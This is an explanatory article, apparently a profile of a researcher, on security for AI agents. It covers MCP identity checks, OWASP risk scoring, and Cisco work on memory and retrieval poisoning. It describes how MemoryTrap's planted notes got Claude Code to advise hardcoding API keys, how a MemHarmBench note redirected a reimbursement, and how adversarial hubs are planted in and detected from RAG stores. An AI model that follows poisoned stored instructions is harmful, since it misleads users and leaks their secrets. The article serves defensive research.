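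The history of the internet suggests that such changes can take decades. HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, became a standard in 2000, yet Bucknall and colleagues note that half of the most popular websites did not use it by default in 2017. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%. DNSSEC is a discouraging precedent for ANS, which applies much the same idea to agents. Both technologies worked, but adopting them took money and effort, and a site gained little by doing so before others did.

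HTTPS spread after certificates became free, browsers began warning users about unencrypted sites and the US government required it for federal websites. Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar steps for MCP, such as free automatic scanning of servers and a warning when an agent connects to an unverified one. The problem is somewhat urgent because one count found more than 70,000 possible MCP servers by February 2026. Bucknall and colleagues claim only that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, not that they have shown it already has one.

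Widely used protections may be badly implemented. ETDI can use OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the password. Bucknall and colleagues cite a test of remote MCP servers in which 96.6% had a flaw in one part of their OAuth setup. MCP has since adopted another method for that part, but still supports the old one so that existing software keeps working. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that identity checks are essential for MCP but "unlikely to be sufficient", because the models can still be tricked.

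Habler and his co-authors can only propose such changes. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, but a small group of maintainers still decides what goes into the protocol. A2A joined the same foundation in August 2026.

### Guidance and scoring at OWASP

At OWASP, besides his work on memory poisoning, Habler co-leads the Securing Agentic Applications workstream, which covers how to design, build and run agents safely.

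Habler is a founding member of AIVSS, an OWASP project for scoring the severity of flaws in AI agents. AIVSS starts from CVSS, the software industry's standard severity scale from 0 to 10, then accounts for features that could make the damage worse, such as how much the agent can do without asking, which tools it can use and whether it keeps memories. The same flaw should therefore score higher in an agent that can make payments unsupervised than in one that only answers questions. As with the mobile-network scores, the result depends on the analyst's judgement.

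Habler is one of many co-authors of *A2AS* (2025), a proposal led by Eugene Neelou. It describes ways to protect agents while they run, such as marking untrusted text before a model reads it. The author list does not show what Habler contributed.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) scored 16 sets of security guidance against 193 threats to systems of several agents. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the work of a large group of volunteers, came first with 65.3% coverage. The scores reflect whether guidance addresses a threat, not whether following it prevents an attack. The researchers used generative AI to draw up the original list of about 1,700 possible threats, and had one certified specialist carry out the first review.

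OWASP's score of 65.3% is probably less impressive than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues also say that no framework covers a majority of any threat category, which seems to contradict that score. Both can be true if their three-point scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is a share of the maximum. Guidance that covered no threats would then still score 33%, and OWASP's average would be about 1.96, just below the 2 that the researchers treat as the minimum to expect.

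## Cisco: attacks on what AI agents remember and retrieve

The protections in Habler's Intuit papers apply when an agent picks a tool or a partner. At Cisco he turned to text that a system stores for later use, such as an agent's own notes or a company's documents. He has done much of this work with Amy Chang, who heads Cisco's research on AI threats. In slides for a Cisco conference, Chang (2026) lists JPMorgan Chase, the US House of Representatives and the US Navy among earlier employers.

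### How notes become instructions

A coding agent starts each session with no memory of the last one, so without notes a programmer would have to explain the same project and habits each time. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, programmers can write files of standing instructions, and the agent can keep its own notes on the user's preferences and corrections, the work in progress, and where to find outside information.

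Claude Code gives the model the beginning of these notes at the start of every session. The version that Habler and Chang tested put the first 200 lines into the system prompt, the basic instructions that shape how the model responds. Ordinary notes, such as where a project keeps its tests, therefore appeared alongside the product's own rules. A sentence that an attacker added there could influence the model as much as a user's real preference.

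### MemoryTrap

Habler and Chang described on Cisco's blog how an attacker could exploit this through a flaw they named MemoryTrap. A user downloads a stranger's project and asks Claude Code to set it up. The agent finds that the project needs extra software packages and offers to install them, and the user agrees. Installing a package can run code that came with it, a well-known weakness unrelated to AI.

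In the demonstration, that code rewrote the agent's notes for every project on the computer. It also changed a general setting to add text to each request, and turned the memory feature back on for anyone who had turned it off. The changes remained after the session ended and after a restart.

Habler and Chang first planted a harmless note telling the agent to begin every reply with a set phrase, which it did. They then planted notes that presented bad security habits as project rules, and asked the agent where to keep an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an outside service. The agent recommended writing the key into the project's source code, where anyone who could read the code would have had it. It offered to set up the files this way, advised against the usual safer methods and gave no warning.

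The demonstration proves that the attack was possible, but Habler and Chang published only individual conversations, not a success rate. Gadgil and colleagues studied a related kind of memory, the instruction files that programmers maintain. They found that outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite these files. But when they planted instructions in the files themselves, those instructions could influence current and later sessions, with success varying widely by model and by the attacker's aim. Getting instructions into memory seems to be the hard part, and MemoryTrap avoided that difficulty by running code instead of relying on the model to make the change.

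Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing users' memories from the system prompt. In his OWASP post, Habler called this "the right fix for the path we found". The notes now have less authority, but Claude Code still loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever is less. Anthropic's documentation describes the notes as "context, not enforced configuration", so the model can ignore a bad one but may still follow it. Gadgil and colleagues got planted instructions to work in programmers' instruction files, which also reach the model outside the system prompt. Habler and Chang did not report repeating their attack on the new version.

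### Who should protect the memory

Anthropic did not accept full responsibility for fixing the flaw. According to Habler and Chang, the company regards the user's account on the computer as fully trusted, so any program running under that account is allowed to change settings and memories. It also holds users responsible for checking the software they install. In his Help Net Security interview, Habler urged strict governance, under which companies would record where each memory came from, give it an expiry date and require explicit authorization for it.

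Anthropic's argument is strong because malicious code that runs as the user can already copy files, steal passwords and tamper with source code, whether or not the computer has an AI agent. Habler's controls wouldn't reliably stop such code either, because it could forge a note's origin or extend its expiry date unless the company kept those records where the user's account couldn't change them.

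Poisoned notes in an agent's memory remain after the user deletes the project, and they affect other projects that never contained the malicious package. Ordinary malware can achieve both, for example by installing a program that starts with the computer. The attacker's more distinctive advantage is that the bad advice comes from a tool the programmer already relies on, and the programmer may then build the weakness into a product. Virus scanners look for harmful programs, so they may miss a note that reads like a project rule.

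In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how well such influence blends in, without running any malicious code. In one example, an expense record names Northstar Travel as the company to reimburse. An imported note instructs the agent to name Harbor Clearing instead in future summaries, and the agent stores this as a rule. After the note is gone, the user asks for a routine summary in a new session. The agent produces a complete summary that names Harbor Clearing as the recipient.

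Across four combinations of agent and model, stored rules from outside content redirected 59 to 76% of later decisions. In about 56% of cases on average, the agent adopted the attacker's choice, completed the task and showed no sign of trouble. These figures cover only cases where the agent had stored the rule. The first task also explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which made the agent more likely to store the rule than it would be in ordinary use.

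In MemoryTrap, Anthropic is right that the decisive failure came when a stranger's code ran, although its own agent had suggested the installation. But its argument does not cover the Harbor Clearing note, because no program ran under the user's account and checking software packages would have revealed nothing. Habler's controls make more sense there, and Claude Code has only some of them. It records when the agent wrote some notes, and users can read, edit or delete all of them. But the notes have no expiry date, and the agent decides what to save.

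### Trust laundering and the question of spread

Habler uses the term "trust laundering" for mixing untrusted material with trusted material until a system treats it all as trusted. For example, an agent might read a stranger's web page about a supplier and save a summary in its notes, next to the user's own preferences. When it consults the notes a month later, nothing in them shows that the summary came from a stranger.

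In the same interview, he said that a poisoned memory could quickly reach other users' conversations or a subagent (a helper to which the main agent delegates work), and might eventually spread through a whole system. The published MemoryTrap test showed an effect only across sessions and projects on one user's computer. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, Claude Code's notes stay on one machine, and most subagents do not receive the main agent's notes. The version Habler and Chang tested may have differed.

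His warning fits systems with shared memory better. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) tested EHRAgent, an agent that answers questions about patients' records, by having one user plant entries in a memory shared with others. The agent then drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions. Checking whose authority each entry carried stopped all of that code from running. Without the check, 44.4% of the attacks succeeded. Completely separating users' memories also worked, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for the full method. This is good evidence for Habler's demand that systems track where a memory came from.

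Labelling the source of stored text helps less. The Agentic AI Foundation's article *Your Agent’s Memory Is a Software Supply Chain* describes tests by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev. A warning that stored text came from another agent reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

OWASP's December 2025 list of leading risks for agents includes an entry for these attacks, "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06). OWASP (2025) used an attack on Gemini's memory as the example when it announced the list. Habler, who co-leads the entry, considers MemoryTrap a clear case of ASI06 because the corrupted text stayed available and kept shaping what the agent did. He is not a neutral judge of this, but the match is easy to see. *StegoMemory* (2026), a study of agents' memory as a channel for hidden messages, also discusses MemoryTrap and ASI06 together.

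### Documents that turn up everywhere

Many companies keep a store of documents for their AI systems to consult. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches this store and gives the model the most relevant documents along with the user's question. The Adversarial Hubness Detector, which Habler and colleagues released in February 2026, scans such a store for planted items. Like his aircraft detector, it looks for departures from the normal pattern. Habler wrote the paper about the tool with Narajala, Chang and Tiffany Saade of Cisco and Stav Koren of Tel Aviv University.

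The search software converts each document and each question into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Some documents, called hubs, appear among the top results for unusually many questions because their embeddings are close to those of so many questions.

Hubs arise naturally, but an attacker can make one by adjusting an item until it lies near a varied sample of questions. Zhang, Suya and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) for a system that finds images from captions. They used 100 sample queries to build a single hub, which ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. To do the same to a company, an attacker would need to add or change an item in its store, know which embedding model it uses and have a fair idea of what people ask.

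The detector runs thousands of sample queries and records how often each document appears near the top. It then has to decide how many appearances are suspicious. Distance from the average is a poor guide, because an extreme hub raises the average and widens the spread, which partly hides it. Habler and colleagues instead use the median, or middle value, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that middle value:

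score = (appearances − median) / MAD

In an invented example, nine documents appear 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 40 times. The median is 2 and the MAD is 1, so the last document scores (40 − 2) / 1 = 38. Habler and colleagues treat scores above 5 as potential threats. With the mean (6.1) and standard deviation (12.0) instead, the same document would score 2.8, below the threshold. Statisticians often multiply the MAD by about 1.48 to make it comparable with a standard deviation, but the document would still score about 26.

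The full detector gives extra weight to appearances near the top of the results and combines this score with other signals. One is the range of subjects for which a document appears. A popular page about mortgages turns up mainly for questions on that subject, while a planted hub may also turn up for recipes and football. The detector also alters the queries slightly and checks whether the document keeps appearing.

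### How many hubs it found

Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items, using the method of Zhang and colleagues. They counted how many hubs a reviewer would find by examining only the highest-scoring items. In each collection, reviewing the top ten items (0.2%) would uncover nine of the ten hubs. Reviewing the top 20 (0.4%) would uncover all ten, along with ten false alarms. In a collection of about 5,000 financial texts, the five highest-scoring items were the five planted hubs.

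The paper also reports that reviewing 0.1% of items found every hub in the image collections. That cannot be right, because 0.1% of 5,000 items is five and each collection contained ten hubs.

In a store of a million passages, 0.2% is 2,000, which would take about 33 hours to review at a minute each. To see what false alarms look like, the team scanned a million real web passages without planting anything. None of the 2,000 highest-scoring passages reached 10, whereas planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored 13 to 17. An operator could therefore save a lot of time by checking only scores above 10. However, those hubs came from collections about 200 times smaller, and the team did not test whether the same gap appears with a hub planted among the million passages.

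Habler and colleagues acknowledge that the detector needs sample queries resembling what people ask, and that an attacker who knows how it works may evade it. The attack they tested was not designed to do so. They say the detector's score becomes less reliable once planted items exceed 10% of a collection, but this happened sooner with computer code. In the code collection, the chance that a planted item would outscore a normal one was 100% when planted items made up at most 2% of the collection, 92% at 5% and 76% at 10%.

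Attackers can also aim a hub at a single subject. The team mixed ten such hubs with 15 harmless ones that appeared for all sorts of queries. A general scan found none of the ten because the harmless hubs took all the top places. A scan limited to queries on the right subject found all ten, but a defender who did not know the target would have to scan subject by subject.

The paper lists attacks that surface for few queries as another weakness, and it is a serious one in practice. Someone who wants to mislead employees about a company's travel policy needs a document that appears for questions about that policy and hardly any others. The detector counts how often documents appear but does not read them, so it could easily miss a hidden instruction. The team lists a scanner for malicious content as future work. Meanwhile, Chang, Habler and Narajala recommend scanning flagged documents separately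 in *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised*. They also say the research underlies part of AI Defense, Cisco's commercial security product.

Hubs could also threaten an agent's notes if the agent searches its memory the same way. Root, at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, studied this combination of the two attacks in *Hub-based memory poisoning*.

Habler's most recent signed piece appears to be the May 2026 OWASP post on memory. Chang has continued to write for Cisco. In November, Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that Cisco would use an Anthropic model to probe AI systems for weaknesses.
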